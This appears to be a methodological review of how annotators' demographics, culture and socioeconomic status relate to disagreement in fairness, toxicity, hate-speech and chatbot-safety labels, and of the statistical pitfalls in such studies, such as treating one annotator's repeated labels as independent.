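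Better predictions may also improve the final filter less than hoped. Without any fairness training, Dorner and colleagues' filter gave the same verdict on both comments in 82.1% of the pairs that people thought deserved similar treatment. Training on all the machine-written pairs raised this to 96.5%. Using the human labels to remove unsuitable pairs before training gave 97.4%, which was not a clear improvement, and the filter was no better at detecting toxicity. Most of the pairs were suitable to begin with. When the researchers added 10,000 bad pairs, removing unsuitable ones raised the filter's balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%, although the first figure varied widely between runs.

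### Letting the groups' models vote

A model trained on everyone's labels gives most weight to the groups with the most annotators. Lerner and colleagues tried to correct this with an ensemble, a set of models whose majority vote decides the answer for each pair. They used separate models trained on labels from women, men, White people, non-White people, each of the two age groups and each of the three political groups. The Republican model's vote therefore counted as much as the Democratic model's, although there were three times as many Democrats.

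The researchers compared the ensemble with the single model on 24 intersections of gender, race, age and politics, such as White Republican men under 38. The ensemble was significantly better for nine of them, and the single model for none. When the researchers looked at each trait separately, the ensemble was significantly better for eight of the nine groups and about equal to the single model for the other, people under 38.

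The smallest intersection consisted of five non-White Republican women aged 38 or over. The single model had a balanced accuracy of 44.7% on their labels, and the ensemble reached 54.8%. Lerner and colleagues count this as a significant gain, but five other women with the same background might have answered quite differently.

The number of people in each intersection is uncertain. The sizes published with the ensemble results add up to 2,598 annotators, 17% of them under 38. But Lerner and colleagues give the under-38 share of the same combined data as 54% in the appendix. At least one of these figures must be wrong or count something else, so the ensemble's results by age need checking against the data.

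It is also unclear whether giving the groups equal votes caused the improvement. Combining several models often improves accuracy even when the models differ only by chance, because their errors partly cancel. Lerner and colleagues don't report a comparison with an ensemble of nine models trained on random sets of annotators that match the groups in size. If that ensemble did just as well, the benefit would come from combining nine models, not from representing nine groups.

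### Newer models

A stronger language model might predict the contested pairs better than BERT, but giving it each annotator's demographic group may still not improve its predictions much. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained Llama 3, a much larger model than BERT, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. The labels covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment, but not fairness.

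The model predicted an annotator's labels on new texts better when it received their age, gender, race and education, and improved much more when it received only a code number identifying the person. The four traits made almost no difference for annotators whose labels it had never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the traits had helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data and so identified them as a code number would, which meant the model had learned the habits of individual annotators and very little about their groups.

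Training on one group's ratings can still change how a model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Their regression, unlike Lerner and colleagues', gave each participant a separate baseline. They also used equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Across seven language models, training on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than training on men's. The difference was small (0.035 on their toxicity score) but statistically significant.

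The two findings are compatible because Ali and colleagues measured what the trained models wrote, while Orlikowski and colleagues measured how well a model predicted individuals' answers. Average differences between groups can shift a model's behavior but be too small to predict how any one member would answer. Neither study covered equal treatment, but researchers could repeat both tests on fairness judgments using Lerner and colleagues' public labels.

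## Testing whether disagreement follows group lines

If six of ten annotators call it unfair to delete only one of the comments about Muslims and Lutherans and four disagree, the split can have at least four causes. Some annotators may have clicked without reading. The pair may be ambiguous, for example if the writer could be joking. Some people are stricter than others about everything. People who share a religion, an age or an upbringing may see the pair the same way. The remedy depends on the cause, since a builder can remove careless annotators, reword an ambiguous pair, hire more people of any background, or recruit from particular groups.

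Ten labels on one item aren't enough to tell which cause produced the disagreement. The causes are easier to tell apart when each person has labelled many items.

| Cause | Pattern in the labels | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One person's answers have little to do with the items | Repeat some items and look at completion times |
| Ambiguous item | People of every background split on the same item | Reword the item and ask again |
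| Individual temperament | One person is stricter or more lenient on most items | Compare that person with others of the same background |
| Shared background | Many members of a group differ from other people in the same direction | Ask new members of the group |

Carelessness is easy to confuse with the effect of a shared background, because both can make a rater disagree with the majority. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed the chatbot-safety ratings that became the DICES dataset. They checked for rushed answers, uniform answers and raters who disagreed with others unusually often, and inspected suspicious answers by hand before excluding 31 people. The manual inspection matters because an honest rater from a small group with different views may also disagree often.

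Software that estimates annotators' competence can make the same mistake. MACE, a widely used program, treats each item as having one correct label and any departure from it as an error. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) instead let each group have its own correct label. They tested their model on simulated labels from 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

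NUTMEG needs someone to define the groups, and it assumes that all attentive members of a group give the same answer. A careful annotator who disagrees with their own group therefore looks careless. The test used simulated annotators who followed the same assumption, so it couldn't reveal this weakness. NUTMEG also overestimated the disagreement between groups when there was very little.

### How one strict annotator becomes a group effect

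Suppose eight annotators each judge 50 comment pairs, and a researcher wants to know whether age affects their answers. The table shows how often each annotator said "unfair".

| | Under 38 | 38 and over |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 20 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Second annotator | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Third annotator | 30 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Fourth annotator | 25 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |

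The fourth older annotator accounts for the whole 12-point gap. The other three said "unfair" 75 times out of 150, which is exactly the younger group's rate. But a test that treats the 400 labels as independent gives the gap a standard error of 4.9 points and a p-value of about 0.015, so the researcher would conclude that older people favor equal treatment more.

A multilevel model guards against this by giving every annotator and every item a separate baseline. In its simplest form it is

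yᵢⱼ = a + b × olderⱼ + uⱼ + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer to item i (1 for "unfair" and 0 otherwise), and b is the difference between the age groups. uⱼ is how much stricter annotator j is than others in the same age group, vᵢ is how readily people call item i unfair, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. The model assumes that the uⱼ values follow a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width from the data. For yes-or-no answers, researchers usually fit a logistic version of this equation.

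In this example b is still 12 points, but its standard error is much larger. If a group has J members who each give m labels, the variance of the group's average is approximately

σᵤ²/J + σₑ²/(J × m)

where σᵤ² is the variance between people's baselines and σₑ² is the variance of what remains. Extra labels from the same people shrink only the second term. The standard error rises from 4.9 to about 13 points, so a gap of 12 could easily be chance. To find out whether age matters, the researcher needs more people. The item baselines provide similar protection if one group happens to receive more of the items that most people call unfair.

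### POPQUORN and its reanalysis

The POPQUORN dataset has produced a dispute of this kind. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced the dataset, which contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 people. Pei and Jurgens recruited the annotators on Prolific, aiming to match the United States population in sex, age and race. The annotators rated how offensive online comments were, rated how polite emails were, answered reading-comprehension questions, or rewrote emails to make them more polite.

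Pei and Jurgens say that background mattered in all four tasks, but they report regressions for only three, omitting the rewriting task. The table shows the statistically significant differences by race, age and education. Annotators rated offensiveness and politeness from 1 to 5, and reading scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Race (compared with Asian annotators) | Age (compared with 18–25) | Education (compared with high school) |
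|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black +0.18, White −0.10, Hispanic −0.41 | 60–64 +0.31, over 65 +0.12; 25–39 and 45–54 lower by 0.09 to 0.19 | None |
| Politeness | Black +0.19, White +0.06 | Every older group higher, by 0.08 to 0.31 | College −0.15, graduate degree −0.14 |
| Reading | Black −0.09, White −0.06, Hispanic −0.15 | 40–59 higher by 0.07 to 0.12 | Graduate degree +0.06 |

Men and women did not differ significantly on offensiveness, while non-binary annotators gave ratings 0.24 points lower than men's.

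These regressions included a baseline for each item but not for each annotator, although each person who rated offensiveness or politeness supplied about 50 labels. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) refitted the offensiveness regression, adding a baseline for each of the 262 annotators.

| Group (reference group) | Difference without annotator baselines | Standard error | Difference with annotator baselines | Standard error | New p-value |
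|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (Asian) | +0.18 | 0.04 | +0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic (Asian) | −0.41 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Non-binary (men) | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Age 25–29 (over 65) | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The demographic differences hardly changed, but their standard errors grew to about three and a half times their original size, and none of the differences remained significant. The design-effect formula gives the same increase for 50 labels per person if the correlation between one person's labels is about 0.24.

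Offensiveness ratings may still differ by race and age despite the new result. The 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from −0.13 to +0.50, which includes both no difference and a fairly large one. With the same mix of people, a study would need roughly 1,500 annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19. POPQUORN had enough labels for that, but too few people labelled each task.

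Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with older offensiveness scores for the same comments. The older scores had a correlation of 0.66 with White annotators' average ratings and about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. They infer that the older scores came mostly from White people. Group size may explain much of this gap. If the sample mirrored the country, a typical comment received about six ratings from White annotators and only one from a Black annotator, and a single rating is noisier than an average of six. A rough calculation from the annotators' agreement (an alpha of 0.29) suggests that the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

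### Effects that depend on the text

A main effect is a difference that applies to every text, such as older people rating everything as slightly more offensive. An interaction is a difference that depends on something else, such as older people giving higher ratings only when a comment contains a slur. In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues looked for both in four datasets about harmful language, always including baselines for annotators and items. They tested 455 to 1,652 possible effects per dataset, covering annotators' traits, text features and combinations of these.

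In POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, no annotator trait survived as an effect on its own. Of the seven effects that did survive, five were features of the text, such as negative words, and two were interactions between a text feature and an annotator trait. Hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and the effect of naming people differed by gender.

The results for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus were similar. Of the 15 effects that survived, 11 were features of the text and none was a single annotator trait. One combined two traits, with older people giving lower ratings than younger people among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals. The other three combined a trait with a feature of the text. In one of these, Hindu annotators rated comments containing slang and misspellings as less hateful. Maurer and colleagues think this effect is an accident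 of who received which comments, so a surviving effect may not be real.

The third dataset, D3CODE, has over 4,000 annotators from several countries and about 32 labels per item. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided its annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds who had labelled the same items, to see what a dataset builder would get by hiring a second, similar pool. In both halves, disagreement followed one trait on its own, a questionnaire score for how much a person cares about protecting vulnerable people. It also followed four combinations of traits in both halves, all involving annotators from Egypt or China, such as living in Egypt combined with age.

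About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, which is roughly what one should expect from small effects even if all of them are real. If each half has a 70% chance of detecting a given effect, 49% of the effects will appear in both halves and 91% in at least one, so only 54% of those detected will appear in both.

Maurer and colleagues analyzed three random subsets of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, about 16% of the whole. Only two annotator characteristics remained on their own in all three analyses: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment being rated, and whether they thought the site should remove it. Both answers come close to repeating the toxicity rating. Including them can also conceal an effect of background. If older people rate a comment as more toxic because they want it removed, age will explain little in a model that already includes whether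 they want it removed.

### Whether the method hides small effects

With hundreds of possible effects, some will look important by chance. Maurer and colleagues therefore used a horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that most effects are close to zero but a few may be large. This prior pulls small or uncertain estimates strongly toward zero and leaves large, well-supported ones almost unchanged. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval excluded zero. They describe the approach as conservative.

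This kind of method can miss small real effects, because the prior pulls estimates such as a difference of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.16 toward zero. Maurer and colleagues tried three versions of the prior and two kinds of regression on POPQUORN, and the estimates always correlated at 0.91 or more. But every version used a horseshoe prior, so the comparison doesn't measure what shrinkage removed.

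The simpler regression in the table above is more informative because it used no shrinkage and still found no significant demographic differences. So the small number of people is enough to explain the result for POPQUORN. Maurer and colleagues don't report a similar check for the other datasets, where shrinkage might have hidden effects that an ordinary multilevel regression would detect.

Some of the interactions may instead be false positives. The model lets each annotator be more or less strict overall, but assumes that people of the same age respond equally to hateful words. A few older annotators who react strongly to slurs, with 50 labels each, could therefore create an apparent interaction between age and slurs, just as the strict annotator created an age effect. Letting each annotator's response to hateful words vary too (a "random slope") would solve this. Maurer and colleagues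 say this would have taken too much computing power with so many effects, but a researcher with one or two specific questions could do it.

### Why a group average may not predict a person

A real difference between groups can be useless for predicting individuals' answers. Suppose 60% of older annotators and 50% of younger ones call a comment pair unfair. If the groups are the same size, guessing "unfair" for everyone is right 55% of the time. Knowing each person's age doesn't help, because no other guess is better for either group. Assuming that a group's average explains what each member does is called the ecological fallacy.

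Age or race can be a better predictor of a rater's answer when an item divides groups sharply. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Guessing these raters' answers from their race would still be wrong about a third of the time. The gap is probably larger than usual, because Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration.

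Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic information improves predictions across a whole dataset. They trained a model on labels from 5,002 annotators in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, with a separate output for each annotator. They then added a component shared by everyone in the same group, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between the groups, which kept the model the same size but made the groups meaningless.

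The real groups did no better than the shuffled ones. For women's labels, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. No difference was statistically significant for any of the four traits. But every version of the model had already learned from each person's own labels, about 22 on average, so the experiment shows only that knowing a person's group adds little when the model already has their past labels. It also used one trait at a time and comments on all subjects. Orlikowski and colleagues expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups.

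Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 study with Llama 3 combined four traits, but this still barely improved predictions for annotators the model had never seen. Two of the study's five tasks used POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, and the size of the differences between annotators in that dataset helps explain the result. POPQUORN's published standard errors imply that individual annotators' baselines for offensiveness have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, three times the estimated difference between Black and Asian annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that giving the model an ID number for each annotator brought its predictions closer to the real spread of answers on texts that people disagreed about.

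Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the 2023 result. They argue that about 20 labels are too few to train a separate output for each person, and that researchers should combine all the traits. Their model turns each annotator's traits into a list of numbers. Training moves two people's lists closer together when the two people give the same label to a text, and further apart when they disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues.

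| Model | Hate speech (F1) | Toxicity (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and combined traits | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Text only, with RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.613 |
| Text and combined traits, with RoBERTa | 0.710 | 0.645 |

Traits appear to help a great deal in the first three rows, but they helped less when Zhang and Çöltekin used RoBERTa, a different language model, to process the comments. The text-only version then almost matched the full one on hate speech, and the gain on toxicity was much smaller than before. Even the remaining gains may not come entirely from the traits, because the text-only models were trained on majority votes and the others on individual labels.

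Zhang and Çöltekin also held out texts rather than people. Of the 2,316 annotators in the hate-speech data, 2,315 appeared in the training set and 2,263 in the test set. With seven or more traits per person, many combinations must be rare or unique, so they could identify individual annotators as the code numbers did in the 2025 study. The new results therefore don't show that traits would help the model predict a new annotator's answers.

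Education had the strongest pattern in the trained lists. For hate speech, an annotator's nearest neighbors shared that person's level of education 2.6 times as often as expected by chance, and for toxicity, 2.9 times as often. However, the lists start from the traits, so two people with the same education are likely to be closer together even before training. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would show how much of the pattern comes from how people answered.

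### Measuring polarisation

Averages and predictions can both miss a comment that splits people into opposing camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos look for such splits directly with a measure called nDFU, which runs from 0 for a single peak of opinion to 1 for two equal, separate peaks. It takes these steps:

1. Count how many people chose each point on the rating scale, and find the most popular one.
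2. Move away from that peak in both directions and find the largest rise from one point to the next.
3. Divide that rise by the height of the main peak.

Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5, and the counts are 5, 1, 0, 0 and 4. The main peak is at a rating of 1, and the largest rise moving away from it is from 0 to 4, so nDFU is 4/5, or 0.8. Counts of 1, 2, 5, 2 and 0 only fall on either side of the peak, so nDFU is 0. The measure needs at least three ordered answers, because with only two, such as "unfair" and "not unfair", there can't be a second peak and nDFU is always 0.

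If gender explains a split, men and women should each be less divided among themselves than the whole group is. But small groups can look united by chance. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore randomly divide each comment's annotators into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and calculate the average polarisation within these random groups. They then average over all the comments that show some polarisation and compute

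(real groups' polarisation − random groups' polarisation) / (1 − random groups' polarisation)

A value far from zero means that the real group differs from random groups of the same size. Its sign is hard to interpret, because under this formula a positive value means that the group's members are more divided than those of random groups, whereas the paper interprets it as the group disagreeing with everyone else. The safest reading is that the significant results show which traits are linked to polarisation, but not how they are linked to it.

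Race was significant in three of the four datasets: both parts of DICES and the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues. Gender was significant in DICES-990 and in a smaller hate-speech dataset by Sap and colleagues. The values for men and women in DICES-990 were small (0.028 and −0.025). The largest value in any dataset, 0.53 for transgender annotators in the toxicity data, is based on only 31 labels.

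### Polarisation that fits no grouping

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also tested whether any grouping of annotators, even by unrecorded traits, could explain a split. For each comment with about five annotators, they checked every set of at least three. On some comments, even the set that agreed most was polarised. They suggest that the few annotators asked did not include a group that could explain the disagreement.

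Part of this result has a simpler explanation. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them leave a gap in the scale, so every group looks polarised. With eleven people and five possible ratings, at least three must choose the same rating, and those three form a group with no polarisation. This kind of unexplained polarisation therefore always disappears once an item has eleven annotators, whatever the annotators think. On a three-point scale such as the one in DICES, it disappears with five, which explains why Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found none there. The finding is a good reason to distrust analyses of groups with five annotators per item, but it doesn't reveal a special kind of disagreement.

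To find out how many annotators are enough, they repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and measured how much the estimated polarisation varied from sample to sample. The estimates became steadier as the samples grew, but improved little beyond about 20 annotators per item. Only DICES has many more annotators than that, so the evidence for this figure comes almost entirely from chatbot safety.

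Twenty annotators can still be too few to study a small group, because nDFU requires at least three annotators from that group. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, 20 randomly chosen annotators will include three or more of its members only about 32% of the time.

### Why the findings can both hold

Suppose men rate one comment 5 and women rate it 1, and the ratings are reversed on a second comment. Gender completely explains the split on each comment, but men and women have the same average rating, so a multilevel model would show no main effect of gender. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos calculate polarisation separately for each comment so that opposite splits don't cancel out. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Maurer and colleagues, who found few main effects of traits but several interactions with the text.

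Homan and colleagues applied multilevel models to the chatbot-safety ratings and also found that race and gender interacted, especially for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. Only ten of the 252 raters were Indigenous, so the result for Indigenous raters needs confirmation from more people.

The polarisation results also have a weakness, because the random groups appear to be redrawn for each comment. In DICES-350 the same people rated every conversation, so a few unusual members of a real group affect that group's result throughout the dataset, while redrawing spreads their influence across the random groups. This can make a trait look significant for the same reason the strict annotator did. A stricter test would shuffle the traits between people, keep each person in the same shuffled group for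 the whole dataset, and repeat this many times.

### Applying the tests to fairness labels

All of these studies concern offensiveness, toxicity, hate speech, politeness, reading or chatbot safety. Refitting Lerner and colleagues' regression on equal treatment as a multilevel model could also show whether women and men differ more on pairs about gender than on pairs about religion. The model would let the effect of a pair's subject vary from person to person. Shuffling gender between people, while keeping each person's 20 labels together, would show how large a difference chance can produce.

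The number of annotators limits how small a gap between groups such a test can detect. If the correlation between one person's labels is 0.24, as in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, a test with 1,000 annotators and 20 labels each has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about five percentage points between two equal halves of the pool. When a group of 50 people is compared with the other 950, the gap would have to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection.

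## Choosing which backgrounds the pool must cover

No pool can balance every trait that might affect its members' judgments. If a dataset builder divides annotators by age, gender, religion, politics and education, with three levels for each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and 1,000 annotators spread evenly would give about four people per combination. Setting a quota for each level of each trait is easier, because there are only 15 quotas to fill, but it may leave some combinations empty.

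*Who and What?* points out that even when a dataset's annotators mirror the population, many of its items may be labelled only by members of the majority. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and five random annotators label each item, the chance that none of the five belongs to the group is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It takes 29 annotators per item to bring this below 5%.

Assigning items deliberately can help a small group cover more of the dataset. In a survey the size of Lerner and colleagues', with about 13 answers for each of 1,500 comment pairs, random assignment would leave a group that makes up 10% of the pool missing from about 25% of the pairs. But its members would give about 2,000 answers, enough to cover every pair if the builder spread them evenly. With only five annotators per pair, the group would give about 750 answers and could cover at most half of the pairs. To cover the rest, the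 builder would have to recruit more members of the group than its share of the population would suggest.

### Who records socioeconomic status

Many fairness questions concern jobs, housing, credit or benefits, so an annotator's own economic position could plausibly affect the answer. Yet dataset builders seldom balance their pools by it. Some measure it by asking about education, income or occupation, while others ask people to place themselves on a scale of social standing from 1 to 10. *The AI Gap* (2025), a survey of 1,000 people about their use of language technology, counts 1–3 as lower class, 4–7 as middle and 8–10 as upper. It also asked about participants' jobs, their parents' education and jobs, and whether they owned or rented their homes. A fairness survey could ask the same questions.

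| Dataset | Education | Income | Occupation or employment | Perceived standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kumar and colleagues (toxicity) | Yes | No | No | No |
| POPQUORN (offensiveness and other tasks) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| PRISM (chatbot safety) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DICES-990 (chatbot safety) | Yes | No | No | No |
| D3CODE (offensiveness) | No | No | No | Yes |

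Zhang and Çöltekin write that the toxicity data includes income, but Kumar and colleagues' questionnaire has no income question, and Zhang and Çöltekin's own results table gives income only for the hate-speech data.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) lists the education and income of about 7,900 American crowd workers who labelled the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

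| Trait | Level | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Education | High school or less | 11.4% |
| | Some college or a two-year degree | 39.3% |
| | Bachelor's degree | 36.8% |
| | Higher degree | 12.6% |
| Income | Under $10,000 | 4.7% |
| | $10,000–50,000 | 42.0% |
| | $50,000–100,000 | 38.9% |
| | $100,000–200,000 | 12.8% |
| | Over $200,000 | 1.5% |

About half of these annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with roughly a third of American adults at the time. Only 11% had no education beyond high school, compared with well over a third of adults. Lerner and colleagues' pool had an even larger share of graduates. The income figures are harder to use because the $10,000 to $50,000 bracket groups people in poverty with people on ordinary salaries.

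Pools recruited outside the big crowdsourcing sites can be even more educated. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) describes 170 people who labelled Icelandic blog comments, of whom 65% had a degree and 36.5% had a master's. They gave an average of 114 labels each, but the median was 27.5, so a minority supplied most of the labels. In such a dataset, the backgrounds of the most active annotators matter more than the makeup of the whole pool. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets of argument quality ratings. Where the education of in-house annotators was reported, they had higher education, often in language technology or a related field.

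### What education, income and standing change

Kumar and colleagues found that more educated annotators flagged more comments as toxic. With other traits held constant, the odds of flagging a comment were 1.14 times as high for people with a college education as for those with only a high-school education, and 1.37 times as high for those with an advanced degree. If the high-school group flagged 30% of comments, the college group would flag about 33% and the advanced-degree group about 37%. The regression allowed for more variation between people than independent labels would produce, so repeated labels are less of a problem for this result than for Pei and Jurgens' results.

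In the hate-speech data, the pattern was reversed. Giorgi and colleagues found that annotators with a high-school education tended to label more posts as hateful than others did, while those with a PhD tended to label fewer. The age pattern also reversed. Kumar and colleagues found that annotators aged 18 to 34 flagged more toxicity than those aged 35 to 44, whereas Giorgi and colleagues found that teenagers and young adults labelled less hate than older people. The studies used different questions and comments, and Giorgi and colleagues compared one trait at a time, so an apparent effect of education could come from age or religion. A builder who knows that the pool has too many graduates can't tell from these studies whether its fairness labels are too strict or too lenient.

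The evidence on income is thinner. In *Who and What?*, neither income nor education had a detectable effect of its own on hate-speech ratings, although that analysis could miss small effects. Education mattered only in combination with the text, because the relationship between ratings and words that express uncertainty varied with education. In Zhang and Çöltekin's model, annotators' nearest neighbors shared their income bracket about twice as often as expected by chance, but this evidence is as weak as the similar result for education.

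In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recorded annotators' perceived standing because it might distort comparisons between countries. In *Who and What?*, standing alone had no effect that appeared in both halves of the D3CODE pool. Standing combined with living in Egypt, and with living in China, did have an effect in both halves, so the link between standing and offensiveness ratings seems to vary between countries. That would be unsurprising, since people judge their standing against their own society. Someone in Egypt and someone in Australia who both choose the middle of the scale may have very different incomes.

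Education is the only one of these four measures with direct evidence linking it to judgments of equal treatment, which comes from Lerner and colleagues' survey. The effects of income, occupation and perceived standing appear to be untested. Dong and colleagues came closest by comparing welfare claimants with other people, but they didn't ask what is fair, and claiming benefits is not the same as having a low income. Studies of race or region can't show these effects, because a difference between Black and White annotators doesn't show how rich and poor annotators of either race would differ.

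### Balancing combinations of traits

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, kept the number of combinations manageable by choosing only three traits for DIVE, their dataset on the safety of AI-generated images. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, and the researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each through Prolific. After they excluded careless raters, 637 remained. At $22.50 per person, recruiting even 23 people for each combination costs about $15,500 before fees. Doing the same for 243 combinations would cost about $126,000.

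Each participant rated about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the prompts that produced them. In choosing the images, the researchers favored ones that earlier raters had disagreed on. Participants said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

The differences between broad groups were small. When a woman and a man rated the same image, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The equivalent figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z (aged 18 to 27) and Generation X (44 and over). When people guessed what others would think, the first two figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Asking raters to guess other people's opinions may therefore reveal less of the difference between groups than asking for their own.

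To find out whether members of a group share a view, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Both kinds of agreement are corrected for chance. If agreement were 0.33 within a group and 0.24 between the group and other people, the index would be about 1.38. A value of 1 means members agree with one another as much as with outsiders. The index doesn't show whether a group is stricter or more lenient than others, and it can be high even when members agree only weakly.

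Generation Z as a whole had an index of 1.03 (1.04 in the published table), but Black members of Generation Z had an index of 1.38 (1.39 in the published table). The index was 1.29 for Black millennials, 1.06 for Black members of Generation X and 1.12 for Black raters overall. A builder who balanced the pool only by age would have seen almost no sign that young Black raters shared a distinct view.

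Narrower groups are not always more cohesive. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the values for Black raters overall, Black millennials and Black members of Generation Z were significant. No combination of age and gender had a significant value even before correction, and East Asian members of Generation X had an index of 0.83, which means they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. The evidence for small groups is also thin. Each of the 30 combinations supplied only about one rating per image, so young Black raters were usually represented by one man and one woman.

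A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues gives a better idea of what a narrow pool would miss. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everybody else, then counted the images that, in at least half of the draws, the group's average marked as unsafe and the others' average marked as safe. Of the 450 images about bias, 24 to 28 met this condition for each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups. A pool without one of these groups would therefore have given a different answer on about 6% of the images about bias.

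DIVE's pool is unusually well balanced on three traits, but the dataset doesn't record education or income, so nobody can check whether its annotators are richer or more educated than the public.

### Cultural background

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether people's geographic origin affects their safety judgments after allowing for age, gender and ethnicity. They found only eight safety datasets that recorded both origin and demographics. They assigned each annotator to a cultural zone, a group of countries whose people give similar answers in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The zones don't always follow geography; the Philippines, for example, belongs to the Latin American zone.

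The researchers fitted multilevel models, first adding age, gender and ethnicity, and then cultural zone, and measured how much each step reduced the unexplained differences between annotators' baselines.

| Dataset | Reduction from age, gender and ethnicity | Further reduction from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | None |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.5% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.1% |
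| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | 10.5% (not significant) | 2.1% (not significant) |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Cultural zone significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, with an average reduction of 4.6% across all eight. The average falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames, where people from each culture rated their own set of images, so differences between zones could come from the images instead of the people. Culture seems to matter in most of these datasets, but the traits leave the great majority of the differences between annotators unexplained.

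The controls were also incomplete. CulturalFrames and D3CODE don't record ethnicity. The models left out education, which five of the datasets record, and perceived standing, which D3CODE records. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported a high level of English. This probably favors educated people in countries where English is mainly a school subject, so comparisons between regions may partly reflect who was able to take part.

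An annotator's background can have a small effect on average and still change the labels of particular items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four broad groups by their values and looked for items that exactly one group would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of the items in most datasets. One such comment asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight annotators from secular countries in one group found it offensive, but all five from more religious countries in another did.

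The 10% figure is a rough estimate. Some items qualified with only three annotators from a group, so part of it must be due to chance. The figure also depends on how sure the researchers wanted to be, and it fell to about 3% when they raised the required probability from 50% to 70%.

D3CODE shows how hard it is to fill even simple quotas across many countries. Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Within each region they wanted no more than 60% men or 60% women, and at least 15% of annotators aged 50 or over. In the published counts, the older group made up only 13% of annotators in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. Women and people over 50 were also slightly more likely to say they didn't understand a comment. The researchers removed those answers, which slightly reduced both groups' share of the remaining data.

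### When annotators share the target's identity

An annotator's background may matter most when the item is about people like them. Giorgi and colleagues tested this with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 135,556 labels and records whom each post targets. They took every pair of labels on the same post in which one annotator belonged to a group and the other didn't, and calculated two measures:

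- Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the two labels differ.
- Intensity runs from −1 to +1 and shows how one-sided the differences are. It is +1 if the group's member always gives the more hateful label, and 0 if the differences balance out.

Suppose the labels differ in 20 of 100 pairs. If the group's member saw more hate in 15 of these and less in 5, prevalence is 20 / 100 = 0.2 and intensity is (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5.

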